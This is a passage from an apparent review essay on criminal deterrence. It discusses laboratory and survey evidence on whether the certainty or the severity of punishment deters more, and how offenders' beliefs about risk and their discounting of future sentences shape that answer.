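24/7 Sobriety might also work better than HOPE for practical reasons. Although alcohol leaves the body within hours, two tests a day catch most heavy drinking, so detection is much more likely than with HOPE's six drug tests a month. Staying sober also rules out drunk driving, whereas a person who passes every drug test can still commit a burglary.

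## Laboratory experiments, where severity often deters more

The HOPE trials changed the chance, speed and size of punishment all at once, but a laboratory experimenter can change one of them at a time. Participants can typically break a rule for money, for example by skipping a required payment or taking another participant's cash. The experimenter tells them the chance of a check and the fine, then uses a die or a computer to choose whom to check. To compare certainty with severity, the experimenter raises one and lowers the other so that the expected fine stays the same, for example by doubling the chance and halving the fine. Becker's theory then predicts that only people who like or dislike risk will change their behavior.

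In the laboratory, the experimenter sees every violation and nobody goes to prison, so incapacitation and errors in counting crimes don't affect the results. In a master's thesis reviewing these experiments, *Severity versus Probability of Punishment*, Wieclawski (2024) found fewer than two dozen outside tax evasion research. In most of them, severity deterred more than certainty, whereas the field evidence is usually read as showing the opposite.

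### Friesen's experiment

In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) systematically varied the chance of inspection and the size of the fine in an experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, students received a profit and chose either to comply with a regulation at a known cost or to violate it for free and face a stated chance of an inspection and a fine. A random draw at the end picked the round used for payment, and students earned about 30 Australian dollars on average.

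Before the rounds, the students made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $10 or $8, and a risky one, which paid $19.25 or $0.50. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would pick the safe lottery four times, but the students most often picked it six times. Someone who picks the safe lottery at the sixth choice prefers a gamble worth $9.20 on average to one worth $11.75. By this measure, 83% of the students were risk-averse, 13% risk-neutral and 4% risk-preferring.

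In 16 of the rounds, complying cost more than the expected fine. Risk-neutral and risk-preferring people should violate in these rounds, whatever the chance and size of the fine. Risk-averse people may comply to avoid the gamble, and a likely small fine is less of a gamble than an unlikely large one. Compliance should therefore fall as the chance of a fine rises and its size shrinks. In ten other rounds, complying cost less than the expected fine, so only risk-preferring people should violate. The table shows the results for rounds in which complying cost $5.

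| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Students who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10% | $20 | 21% |
| $2 | 20% | $10 | 19% |
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

Compliance dropped from 49% to 17% when the chance of inspection rose from 40% to 60% and the fine fell enough to keep the expected fine at $4. A $5 fine cannot deter anyone from saving $5, however likely the inspection, so the 17% who complied in that round either made a mistake or followed the rule for its own sake.

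When the chance of a fine was low, raising the chance deterred more than raising the fine. With a 20% chance of a $10 fine, 19% of students complied. Doubling the fine raised compliance to 33%, but doubling the chance raised it to 49%, a difference that risk aversion can't explain.

Friesen compared ten pairs of neighbouring combinations of chance and fine in the rounds where violating paid on average. Moving to a higher chance and a lower fine significantly reduced compliance in six pairs, significantly raised it in one, and made no significant difference in three. Using all 16 rounds, Friesen estimated that, at average values, raising the chance of punishment by ten points while cutting the fine to keep the expected fine constant lowers compliance by about 9 percentage points among women and 8 among men. Adding $1 to the expected fine raises compliance by 18 and 16 points respectively,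 so the size of the expected fine matters more than how it is divided between chance and fine. In the ten rounds where complying was cheaper, the combination had no consistent effect. Only five students were risk-preferring, so it should have affected few people in those rounds.

Students who chose the safe lottery more often also complied more often, by 6 or 7 points for each extra safe choice, as the theory predicts. But Friesen did not report whether the most risk-averse students also responded most strongly to the size of the fine, which would be a sharper test.

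### Stealing from classmates

In a 2003 study by Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford, players could contribute to a shared fund, and those who left contributing to others risked punishment. Friesen reports that contributions responded more to the size of the punishment than to its probability.

Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011), in *Theft and Deterrence*, made the offence more like a crime. In Eugene, Oregon, 82 high school students and 34 college students each received between $8 and $16 and could steal up to $8 from an anonymous classmate. The instructions used the words "criminal" and "victim". Each student chose one option from each of 13 menus, and every menu included not stealing. One option was to steal $8 with a 75% chance of being caught and a $5.50 fine. Students who were caught had to return the money and pay the fine. Nearly half the students chose to steal on every menu, and only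 4% never stole.

In an experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues, raising the chance of being caught by one percentage point reduced the probability of stealing by 0.3 percentage points, and raising the fine by $1 reduced it by about 5 points. They conclude that theft responds more to the fine. But in their main estimates, the elasticity of theft is −0.4 with respect to the chance of being caught and −0.30 with respect to the fine, and they report no test of the difference.

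These figures understate the effect of severity, because thieves who were caught also lost their loot. The average amount at stake was $3.82 and the average fine was $2.12, so being caught cost a thief $5.94 on average, and a 1% increase in the fine raised that loss by only 0.36%. If losing a dollar of loot deters as much as a dollar of fine, the elasticity with respect to the whole loss is about −0.8, twice the elasticity with respect to the chance of being caught. On that assumption, the data support the conclusion and fit risk aversion.

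The experiment also confirmed Becker's prediction that the chance of punishment and the size of the fine each deter more when the other is larger. A five-point rise in the chance of punishment reduced stealing by 1.5 points when the fine was $2 and by 2.5 points when it was $3.

### Prisoners and people who like risk

Students may dislike risk more than offenders do. In 1995, Michael Block and Vernon Gerety compared students with prisoners in a game where groups could collude, as firms do when they fix prices. Friesen reports that the students responded more to the fine and the prisoners more to the chance of detection, as Becker's explanation requires. But Block and Gerety found no difference in attitudes to risk when they asked students and prisoners about hypothetical gambles. Something other than attitudes to risk may therefore explain the difference in the game, and nobody had replicated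 it when Friesen wrote in 2009.

Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested the role of risk. They considered three explanations for the stronger effect of certainty in the field: offenders like risk, they care mostly about the present, or they fear the stigma of being caught. Their design excludes delay and stigma, which leaves only attitudes to risk. Severity deterred risk-averse participants more than certainty did, as the theory predicts. Certainty deterred risk-seeking participants more only when the sanction was so severe and frequent that the offence lost money on average. When the offence made money or broke even, certainty had no advantage.

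Engel and Nagin treat this as limited support for the theory. But the theory predicts the same pattern for a simple choice between offending and not offending. Suppose a person will have $20 if they comply and $25, minus any fine, if they violate, and that their utility is the square of their money. The last column shows the guaranteed amount they would value as much as violating.

| Expected fine | Chance of a fine | Fine | Violating is worth |
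|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20% | $20 | $22.47 |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | $21.56 |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | $21.10 |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | $19.62 |

With an expected fine of $4, the person prefers violating to the $20 from complying under either combination of probability and fine. With an expected fine of $6, the person violates if the chance of being fined is 30% and complies if it is 60%. Certainty affects the choice only when violating loses money on average.

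Guilt can change this. If this person's guilt over violating felt as bad as losing $2, they would violate at a 20% chance of the $20 fine but comply at a 40% chance of the $10 fine, even though they would still make money on average by violating. Engel and Nagin could therefore have found that certainty deterred risk-seeking participants with scruples more than severity did, but they did not.

Their result limits Becker's explanation of the field evidence. A taste for risk can make certainty more effective than severity against crimes that lose money on average, but it does little to explain the same pattern for crimes that are profitable on average.

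### Experiments in which certainty won

Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021), in *The relative effectiveness of punishment severity and risk of apprehension*, found that monitoring reduced cheating but heavier penalties did not. They gave 130 students at Khon Kaen University in Thailand a ten-question quiz and paid 30 baht, just under a US dollar, for each correct answer. When the researchers marked the papers, the average score was 3.0. Students who marked their own papers with no check reported an average of 4.3. With a 90% chance of a check, the reported average fell to 3.3. Increasing the penalty from 30% of the reward to an out-of-pocket fine equal to the whole reward made no significant difference.

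The design made any effect of severity hard to detect, because the researchers varied the penalty only where the chance of a check was 1%. A student who falsely claimed three extra answers gained 90 baht, while the largest possible fine cost 3 baht on average.

The groups were also small, with about ten students each. Two groups appear to have had the same rules (a 1% chance of being checked, and loss of the whole reward if caught cheating), yet their average scores were 5.2 and 3.9. That gap is as large as the one between students who could cheat freely and students who couldn't cheat at all.

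Other experiments in which certainty deterred more are harder to dismiss as a group. Wieclawski reports this result for Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), whose participants could lie for money, and for DeAngelo and Charness (2012), who presented the offence as speeding. Nagin and Greg Pogarsky also found in 2003 that certainty had a stronger effect on cheating in a quiz, but Friesen doubts that their changes in probability and penalty were equivalent. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), who studied compliance with environmental rules, found that certainty deterred more when the overall threat was strong. When the threat was weak, raising either certainty or severity had no effect or backfired.

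Results from tax experiments also conflict. Participants receive an income, choose how much of it to report, and face random audits and fines for underpayment. According to Wieclawski, James Alm and colleagues found in 1992 and 1995 that audits mattered more, while a 2003 experiment in South Korea found that fines did. Blackwell's 2010 analysis of many such experiments also found that audits were important, but found mixed effects for fines.

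In Wieclawski's own experiment, participants could take money from a charity. Which deterred more, severity or certainty, depended on whether the instructions described the outcomes as gains or losses and whether the chance of being caught was small or large.

### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Participants in these experiments know the exact chance of a check and the exact fine, so the experiments can't test whether severity has little effect in the field because few people know how severe the punishment is. A burglar, for example, may notice extra patrols but never hear that the legislature has lengthened the sentence for burglary.

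Laboratory fines also arrive almost immediately, and other participants usually don't learn who paid them. In the field, delay weakens the threat of a long sentence, and stigma may make being caught unpleasant whatever the sentence. Engel and Nagin removed both delay and stigma, and severity deterred risk-averse participants more than certainty did. This is consistent with delay and stigma giving certainty its advantage in the field, but a proper test would add them back one at a time. The checks in the Thai experiment were face to face, and Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee suggest that embarrassment made being caught more unpleasant, though they did not measure embarrassment.

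The experiments described here all use small amounts of money, while most field evidence on severity concerns prison. Polinsky and Shavell's account of prison terms suggests that a person can dislike risk over money and still prefer a small chance of a long sentence to a larger chance of a short one, because the first year in prison does the most harm. Students and offenders could then have the same attitudes to risk but respond differently because they face different penalties. None of these experiments tests that possibility.

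In the laboratory, a computer also fines every violation it detects, whereas Andreoni argued that juries convict less often when the penalty is harsher. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) describes an experiment that allows for this effect by letting participants decide whether to punish others.

Laboratory experiments test compensated changes, in which certainty and severity move in opposite directions so that the expected punishment stays the same. Field studies of policing and sentencing have rarely been able to observe such changes, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

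Engel (2016), in *A Random Shock Is Not Random Assignment*, tested whether people react to a change in enforcement differently from how they behave under a settled regime. In Hamburg, 144 people, nearly all students, could take up to 20 tokens from another participant in each round. Those who were caught forfeited the stolen tokens and paid a fine for each one. One regime had a 37.5% chance of a check and a fine of 1.66 tokens per token taken, and the other had a 50% chance and a fine of one token. Stealing broke even on average under both. Each group played eight rounds under one regime, eight under the other, and eight more under the first.

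In the first round, behaviour did not differ significantly between the regimes, and over the first eight rounds there was at best weak evidence that the higher chance of punishment made stealing less frequent. Reactions to the first switch were clearer. Participants who moved to the lower chance and heavier fine stole more often and took more. Those who moved the other way stole somewhat less often, but took more when they did steal. The regimes had little effect on people who had known only one of them, but a researcher who saw only the switches might conclude that certainty affects how often people steal and severity affects how much they take.

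A natural experiment such as the London police deployment also measures people's reaction to a change, which may differ from the lasting effect that governments usually want to know. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Friesen also changed the chance of punishment and the fine from round to round, and severity still had the larger effect in most comparisons.

Engel's results also count against a simple explanation based on risk aversion. A risk-averse person who cares only about money would never steal when the expected gain is zero, but participants stole in roughly 60% to 80% of their choices.

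## Surveys of what people believe about being caught

Outside the laboratory, people have to guess their chance of being caught, and that guess influences whether they offend. Criminologists call it perceived risk and study it mainly through surveys. Penalties also deter only through belief, since a longer sentence can't deter people who haven't heard of it.

Deterrence requires enforcement to change what people believe, and those beliefs to change what people do. In *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (1998) thought that researchers had good evidence that beliefs affect behavior but almost none that enforcement affects beliefs. He warned that a change in policy can't deter crime unless it also changes beliefs.

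### How well people know the risks

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone. They asked how certain, severe and swift punishment for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary was in each person's own county, then compared the answers with official figures for 1988 to 1998. Five measures of punishment and four crimes gave 20 estimates of the link between actual and perceived punishment. Two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 were indistinguishable from zero. Offenders' perceptions of risk did not differ from other people's, according to *Gary Kleck*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of his work. In a later study with the same number of people and counties, residents of counties with more police thought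 arrest was slightly less likely.

These survey answers are noisy. Someone asked what percentage of burglaries lead to arrest may give an almost arbitrary number, yet still know which punishments are more likely or harsher than others. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) allowed for this by comparing rankings instead of percentages, again with 1,500 people in 54 counties. The rankings didn't match the official figures either. *Arrested Development* reports that several earlier studies had found no relationship between actual and perceived risk, a finding the criminologist Raymond Paternoster counted among the "dirty little secrets".

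*Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* makes this criticism of economists, who mostly study crime rates and take the link to beliefs for granted. But the car thieves in Buenos Aires didn't need to know how many officers the city employed, because they could see a guard on the block. Nagin similarly argues that a thief's risk of arrest is negligible if the property is unprotected and untraceable, and close to certain if someone is guarding it. Residents' guesses about the county average are weak evidence of how a thief judges the risk of stealing a particular car. The county surveys therefore weaken the case for policies that offenders can't see, such as longer sentences or a higher conviction rate, more than the case for visible patrols.

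People's beliefs about being caught follow real enforcement in some areas. In surveys that Nagin ran with Steven Klepper, people thought tax authorities were more likely to detect large evasion than small, and more likely to notice false deductions than unreported cash income. Both beliefs are broadly correct. But when Nagin varied the details of imagined drink-driving and date-rape cases, people's estimates of the risk hardly changed.

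### How an arrest changes beliefs

People can also learn about risk from experience. In a 1979 simulation by the economist Philip Cook, robbers knew only what had happened to themselves and a few friends, but their beliefs still followed the real risk very roughly.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence. In a simple version, a person's belief works like a tally of offences and arrests. Suppose a newcomer to crime puts the risk of arrest at 40% and holds this belief as firmly as if he had seen four arrests in ten offences. He then adds his own offences and arrests to the tally. If he commits 90 offences and is arrested for six, the tally becomes 10 arrests in 100 offences, and he now puts the risk at 10%.

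| | Perceived risk now | After another offence without arrest | After another offence with arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (4 arrests in 10) | 40% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Experienced offender (10 in 100) | 10% | 9.9% | 10.9% |

For someone with n offences in the tally, an arrest for the next one leaves perceived risk 1/(n + 1) higher than an escape would. The difference is 9 percentage points for the newcomer and 1 point for the experienced offender.

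Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, looked for this pattern in real offenders. They found that offenders who commit one crime and are arrested raise their perceived risk by 6.3% compared with those who are not arrested. The change is small whether that figure means percentage points or a proportional increase. More experienced offenders responded less, as the example predicts. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, perhaps by slightly less.

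The Pathways to Desistance study interviewed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and the Phoenix area over seven years. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), a summary of its results, reports that researchers measured experience by the ratio of arrests to crimes the young people admitted. It estimates that an arrest raised the perceived risk of being caught by about 5% divided by the number of crimes committed, so one arrest after five crimes raised it much less than one arrest after a single crime. Undetected offending lowered perceived risk.

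People can think arrest less likely after being arrested than they did before. If the newcomer commits five offences and is arrested once, his tally goes from 4 in 10 to 5 in 15, and his perceived risk falls from 40% to 33%. Had he escaped all five times, it would have fallen further, to 27%. Tomlinson (2016), in *An Examination of Deterrence Theory*, cites a study in which people with experience of the justice system thought punishment less certain than before, and attributes this to faulty reasoning. But a person who reasons perfectly could reach the same belief if he has escaped arrest for most of his offences.

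The example also suggests why real improvements in policing may take a long time to change what experienced offenders believe. Suppose the true risk of arrest doubles from 10% to 20%, and the experienced offender commits ten more offences and is arrested twice. His tally is now 12 arrests in 110 offences, or about 11%. He would learn faster if he noticed that the police had changed their methods and gave his older experiences less weight.

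Some of the early studies Nagin reviewed found that offenders did not adjust their perceived risk of arrest to their own experience. But the study he considered most relevant, by Julie Horney and Ineke Marshall, found that among more than 1,000 convicted felons, those arrested for a larger share of their crimes perceived a higher risk.

### Why crackdowns fade

Police crackdowns on drink-driving and drug markets usually reduce offending at first, but the effect often starts to fade while the crackdown is still running. Nagin discusses two explanations. People may overestimate the increase in risk and then learn from experience that it is smaller. Or a crackdown may make the risk harder to judge, which deters people until they become familiar with it.

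The second explanation relies on ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on a 50% chance of winning $10 than on a chance that could be anything from 0% to 100%, even though the bets are equally good on average. Offenders with this preference would avoid a crime whose risk they can't estimate. Loughran and colleagues found some support for this. Among young offenders who saw the risk of income-generating crimes as fairly low, perceived risk deterred more when they were less sure about it.

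If uncertainty deters, police could keep some of the initial effect by moving patrols unpredictably between places and offences, as the criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed. But if people simply overestimate the risk of being caught during each crackdown, they will probably learn to estimate it more accurately, which would weaken the effect.

### Learning a penalty by receiving it

In August 2007 France introduced minimum prison terms for recidivists, whom French law defines as people convicted of the same or a related type of crime within five years. The law covered a burglar with an earlier shoplifting conviction, but not one with an earlier drug conviction. The reform had been a well-known campaign promise of President Sarkozy's, but only two of 37 articles about it in the newspaper *Le Monde* clearly explained whom it covered.

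*Learning by doing*, an earlier version of Philippe's *Learning by offending* (2024), used this distinction to test what offenders knew. In the months after the law took effect, crimes by recidivists did not fall relative to crimes by first-time offenders and other repeat offenders. Philippe then took people who had committed a crime shortly before or after the reform and followed them for four years after their trial or release. Those sentenced under the new law later committed about 0.15 fewer crimes of the kinds it covered (roughly 12% fewer) and about the same number of other crimes.

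If the longer prison stay, rather than knowledge of the law, had changed these people's behavior, it would probably have affected other crimes too. Offenders who missed their trial, and so never heard the judge explain the law, received the harsher sentences but did not cut back on the crimes it covered. This check is only suggestive, because people who skip their trial may differ from those who attend. Co-defendants who were not sentenced under the law also learned from the trial, but earlier partners in crime and defendants who were in the same courtroom for a different case did not.

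Publicising a law through extra prison and probation is expensive. According to the University of Bristol's *Research Q&A* interview with Philippe, the extra punishment cost €10,000 and deterred 0.16 crimes per offender. That is more than €60,000 per crime deterred, though it leaves out any crimes prevented while people were in prison.

Ignorance of the penalties can't explain every weak response to harsher punishment. The young men in Hjalmarsson's survey noticed that their risk of jail rose when they reached adulthood, but they apparently offended no less.

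### Do beliefs change offending, or offending beliefs?

The simplest way to study how beliefs affect behaviour is a cross-sectional survey, which asks people once about the risks they perceive and the crimes they have committed. Harold Grasmick and George Bryjak published an influential survey of 400 randomly chosen city residents in 1980. Most earlier researchers had found no relationship between perceived severity and offending. Grasmick and Bryjak thought this was because those researchers had ranked the penalties themselves, although one person may dread a fine that another can easily afford. They asked people to imagine the punishment they would receive and say how big a problem it would create for their lives.

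With this measure, people who expected worse punishment reported fewer offences. The correlation was −0.27, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. As Becker's formula predicts, the correlation was stronger among the quarter of people who thought arrest most likely (−0.37) than among the quarter who thought it least likely (−0.06).

But the survey asked about crimes people had ever committed and beliefs they held now. Someone who shoplifted for years without being caught has probably learned that the risk is low. Low perceived risk and frequent offending would then go together even if fear of punishment had never stopped anyone. Criminologists call this the experiential effect.

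A panel study questions the same people more than once, so researchers can compare beliefs with later offending. Paternoster and Iovanni (1986), in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, surveyed 1,173 students at nine American high schools in 1981 and again a year later, asking about petty theft, vandalism, underage drinking and marijuana. Perceived severity had a correlation of −0.27 with offences before the first survey, the same as in Grasmick and Bryjak's data, but only −0.19 with offences in the following year. They did not find that severity had a stronger effect when certainty was high.

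| Correlation of perceived severity with offending | People who thought arrest most likely | People who thought arrest least likely |
|---|---|---|
| Grasmick and Bryjak, past offences | −0.37 | −0.06 |
| Paternoster and Iovanni, past offences | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Paternoster and Iovanni, later offences | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The students were not an ideal group for testing this. On average they thought that the police were unlikely to catch them and that punishment would be a big problem, so few of them can have thought that capture was likely and punishment mild. In the theft experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues, certainty and severity did reinforce each other.

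Paternoster and Iovanni also argued that a question about problems in someone's life measures more than fear of the law, because a teenager may be thinking of angry parents or lost friends. Once they accounted for the expected reactions of other people, the correlation between severity and later offending shrank to −0.07. When they also included friends' behaviour, moral beliefs and parental supervision, neither perceived certainty nor perceived severity had a detectable effect. They warned that the findings applied only to minor offences, and that the law may still work indirectly by shaping moral beliefs or prompting disapproval.

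A panel does not completely remove the experiential effect, because students who had already offended tended to continue (the correlation between earlier and later offending was 0.67). When earlier offending is held constant, the published correlations imply a relationship with later offending of about −0.01 for perceived severity and −0.09 for perceived certainty. This adjustment may overcorrect, since fear of punishment could also have reduced the earlier offending.

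Other researchers objected that a year's delay is too long. They argued that deterrence depends on the risk a person perceives at the moment of temptation, and if beliefs change from month to month, an answer given a year earlier is a poor measure of that risk. Nagin and Paternoster later reanalysed Paternoster's panel data and found clear signs of deterrence even with the delay.

Scenario surveys avoid the delay by describing a specific crime and asking people both how risky it is and how likely they would be to commit it. Nagin reports that people who think punishment is more certain or severe consistently say they would be less likely to offend, for crimes ranging from tax evasion to sexual assault. This persuaded him that beliefs about punishment do deter crime. The weakness of these surveys is that they measure what people say they would do rather than what they do. Cautious or conscientious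 people may also both rate the risk higher and say they are less likely to offend.

The Pathways interviews address some of these problems because they followed serious offenders for years. Offending fell as perceived risk rose from 30% to 90%, and fell more steeply above that. Below 30%, offending did not vary with perceived risk. If this threshold is real, slightly raising a low chance of arrest will have no effect on such offenders. But those who perceive little risk are often the most active offenders, so the lack of variation below 30% may reflect who they are rather than how people respond to small risks.

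### What surveys add to crime statistics

Surveys can count crimes the police never hear about, so they can provide ratios of offences to arrests that police records alone can't. In the Pathways study, young offenders sent to an institution later reported 10.9 offences a year in the community and had 1.2 arrests, or about one arrest for every nine offences. Those on probation reported 8.3 offences and had 0.63 arrests, or about one for every 13. The figures depend on honest answers and good memories, and ordinary surveys include too few robbers or burglars for researchers to learn much about serious crime.

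Surveys can also help explain a fall in crime. Nagin gives the example of a policy of arresting every man who assaults his wife. If assaults fell but few men knew about the policy, deterrence would be an unlikely explanation.

Crime statistics are better than surveys for finding out whether a policy changed behaviour, because a survey that links beliefs to offending doesn't show that the government can change those beliefs. For example, in the Pathways study, young people who expected more severe punishment tended to offend less. Yet among similar offenders, those sent to an institution reoffended about as often as those on probation, and longer stays did not reduce reoffending.

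## Why certainty outweighs severity: present bias, discounting and probability neglect

Some offenders respond weakly even to penalties they know about. For example, the threat of extra prison time attached to Italy's 2006 pardon had no apparent effect on prisoners with long original sentences. Prisoners also know more about penalties than other people do. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) cites a 1968 Californian study in which 62% of prisoners knew the maximum penalties for common crimes, compared with 25% of other people.

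The other explanations concern how people weigh a punishment they know about. They have to account for why raising the chance of punishment by 10% prevents more crime than raising the penalty by 10%, not just why punishment deters weakly.

### Discounting long sentences

Most people care less about an outcome the further off it is. Economists describe this with a yearly discount factor, d, which is the weight a person gives to next year relative to this one. If every year in prison is equally unpleasant and the sentence starts at once, a sentence of T years weighs

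1 + d + d² + … = (1 − d^T) / (1 − d),

measured in first years of prison. Someone with a factor of 0.7 treats ten years in prison as about 3.2 years.

| Yearly discount factor | Weight of 5 years | Weight of 10 years | Effect of doubling the sentence | Effect of doubling the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 5.0 | 10.0 | +100% | +100% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | +77% | +100% |
| 0.74 | 3.0 | 3.7 | +22% | +100% |
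| 0.70 | 2.8 | 3.2 | +17% | +100% |

Doubling a sentence of T years multiplies its discounted weight by 1 + d^T, where d is the annual discount factor, so the proportional increase shrinks as the sentence gets longer. With d at 0.74, doubling a ten-year sentence adds only 5% to its weight. Doubling the chance of punishment always doubles the expected weight, because the chance multiplies the whole sentence.

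Someone who discounts at this rate finds a 20% chance of five years 64% worse than a 10% chance of ten years, although the expected time in prison is the same. This looks like a taste for risk but may just be impatience. Durlauf and Nagin give discounting as a reason to doubt their baseline model's assumption that each extra year hurts more than the last.

Discounting predicts a large gap between certainty and severity only for long sentences. With an annual discount factor of 0.74, doubling a one-month jail term almost doubles its weight, and doubling a fine that is due immediately exactly doubles its weight. If certainty also deters more than severity for fines and short jail terms, discounting cannot be the reason.

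### Estimating offenders' impatience from the Italian pardon

Mastrobuoni and Rivers tested this prediction with the Italian pardon, which added the cancelled part of an old sentence to any new one. The added time is served after the new sentence, so an impatient person should care less about it when the new sentence is long. Mastrobuoni and Rivers followed the released prisoners for 17 months, ten months longer than Drago and colleagues had, and about 22% returned to prison.

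Each person's original sentence served as a guide to the next one. For original sentences under a year, each extra month of threatened prison time reduced the chance of returning to prison by 1.46 percentage points. The reduction was 0.50 points for original sentences of one to two years and close to zero for those above six years. The full model puts the average yearly discount factor at 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). Across that interval, doubling a five-year sentence adds between 12% and 39% to its discounted weight for the offender.

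The estimate helps with a problem in the earlier study of the pardon, which could not tell whether people reoffended less because they faced more time or because they had served less. Mastrobuoni and Rivers argue that the two effects would produce different patterns. If people fear future prison but discount it, the first few months of threatened time should matter most. If people learn crime in prison, and learn it fastest at the start, the last few months of cancelled time should matter most, because cancelling them spared prisoners their earliest months inside. The data fit the first pattern, but the argument fails if prison does most of its damage late in a sentence.

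The people with the shortest sentences do not fit this account well. They had to serve the cancelled time only if their new sentence exceeded two years, so those who expected another short sentence had little reason to worry about it, yet this group responded most. Their response was about three times as strong as the next group's, whereas a discount factor of 0.74 alone would make it only about a third stronger. Mastrobuoni and Rivers handled the two-year rule in three other ways and got factors of 0.77, 0.74 and 0.66, though the last estimate is imprecise. The overall estimate is therefore fairly stable, but discounting may not be the only reason short sentences matter so much.

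Discounting can reconcile two results that seem to conflict. The Italian pardon and California's three-strikes law both reduced reoffending by about 17%, but the pardon lengthened the expected sentence by 37% and the Californian law by 313%. The elasticity is therefore −0.45 for the pardon and −0.055 for the law, about an eightfold difference. With a discount factor of 0.74, however, the pardon increases the discounted sentence by 18% and the law by 24%, because most of the extra time in California is so far in the future that offenders give it little weight. When Mastrobuoni and Rivers simulated a 20-year minimum sentence for the Italians, the predicted elasticity was −0.10, much closer to the Californian figure.

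In their model, increasing the weight of a prison sentence by 10% reduces reoffending by 9.3% in Italy and 7.2% in California. Raising the chance of prison by 10% should have the same effect, because the model multiplies that chance by the weight of the sentence. Nobody has varied the chance of prison for these offenders, so this prediction about certainty is untested.

The estimate also assumes that each year in prison is equally unpleasant. Polinsky and Shavell give reasons to expect the first years to be worst, such as the stigma of having been in prison at all, and these would produce the same pattern without any impatience. Mastrobuoni and Rivers reply that studies of prisoners have found no link between time served and measures of well-being such as depression and anxiety. They also note that the fifteenth year has about 1% of the weight of the first in their estimates. If discounting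 played no part in this, prisoners would be almost indifferent between spending that year in prison and spending it at home, which is hard to believe. Discounting therefore explains part of the pattern, but this argument doesn't establish how much.

### Are offenders more impatient than other people?

Offenders should also be more impatient than average, since the gains from a crime usually come before the punishment. *Time discounting and criminal behavior* (2016) compared a survey measure of patience at age 13 with about 18 years of crime records. People with short time horizons were significantly more likely to become involved in crime. The link was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime.

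*Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people with criminal convictions. Offenders generally chose smaller, earlier rewards more often than other people did, but this preference was only weakly connected with violence. In a British study, released prisoners were more impatient than people without convictions, but current prisoners were not, so impatience may depend on circumstances as well as character.

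The two studies in the review that followed people over time had different results. In one, researchers asked 411 British men at 18, 32 and 48 whether they would rather have a sum of money now or twice as much in a year. Taking the smaller sum implies a yearly discount factor below 0.5, and men who did so had more convictions, even after the researchers accounted for other known risks. The other study followed 215 Dutch parolees with drug or alcohol problems and found no link between impatience and later property or violent crime. All the parolees already had criminal records, so they may have differed too little from one another for a link to be detected.

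These comparisons show that impatient people commit more crime, but not that impatience makes certainty more effective than severity, because someone who cares little about the future should be harder to deter by raising either one.

Estimates of how impatient offenders are vary widely. According to Mastrobuoni and Rivers, Lee and McCrary's best estimate of the yearly discount factor, based on the weak response to turning 18 in Florida, was no higher than 0.022, though their data couldn't exclude larger values. At 0.022, a person gives a punishment a year away about 2% of the weight of an immediate one. An earlier version of the Florida study, *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, concluded that potential offenders were "extremely impatient, myopic, or both".

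The Italians were 38 years old on average and knew their own threatened sentences, so they may simply have been older and better informed. But offenders don't seem to become more patient with age. The estimated discount factor in the Italian data falls from 0.78 at age 26 to 0.68 at 51, perhaps because only the most impatient are still offending in middle age. Fewer than 1% of the sample were under 22, so the data can't show whether teenagers are different.

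A factor of 0.74 can't explain the Florida result. If everyone had served the average time in custody, discounting by that factor would reduce the 230% increase at age 18 only to about 210%, because almost all of the time falls within the first year. Some sentences were much longer than average, but a large increase in punishment that would come soon still apparently deterred few teenagers. They may have been far more impatient than the Italians, or have thought very little about punishment.

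### Present bias

Steady discounting treats every year's delay alike. Present bias is an additional preference for what happens now over everything later. The usual way to describe it is to multiply all future outcomes by a number β below 1, on top of the steady discounting. If Y is what the crime is worth tonight and S is the discounted weight of the sentence in money, a risk-neutral person offends if

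Y > βpS.

Suppose a burglary is worth $1,000 to someone and carries a 10% chance of a sentence he considers as bad as losing $15,000. Without present bias, he weighs the expected sanction at $1,500 and does not commit the burglary. If present bias halves the weight he gives to future costs (β = 0.5), the sanction feels like $750 and he commits it. Doubling either the chance of punishment or the severity of the sentence would bring the figure back to $1,500. Present bias weakens certainty and severity by the same proportion. It therefore explains why punishment deters weakly and why people commit crimes they later regret, but not why certainty deters more than severity.

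The result changes if part of the punishment is immediate. A shoplifter caught at the door faces handcuffs and a night in a cell immediately, and a sentence months later. Suppose the immediate part is as bad as losing $3,000 and the sentence as bad as losing $12,000. Without present bias, doubling the sentence raises the total by 80%. If β is 0.5, the increase is only 67%, while doubling the chance of being caught still raises the threat by 100%. Present bias can therefore widen the gap between the effects of certainty and severity, but only for offenders whom the police catch quickly.

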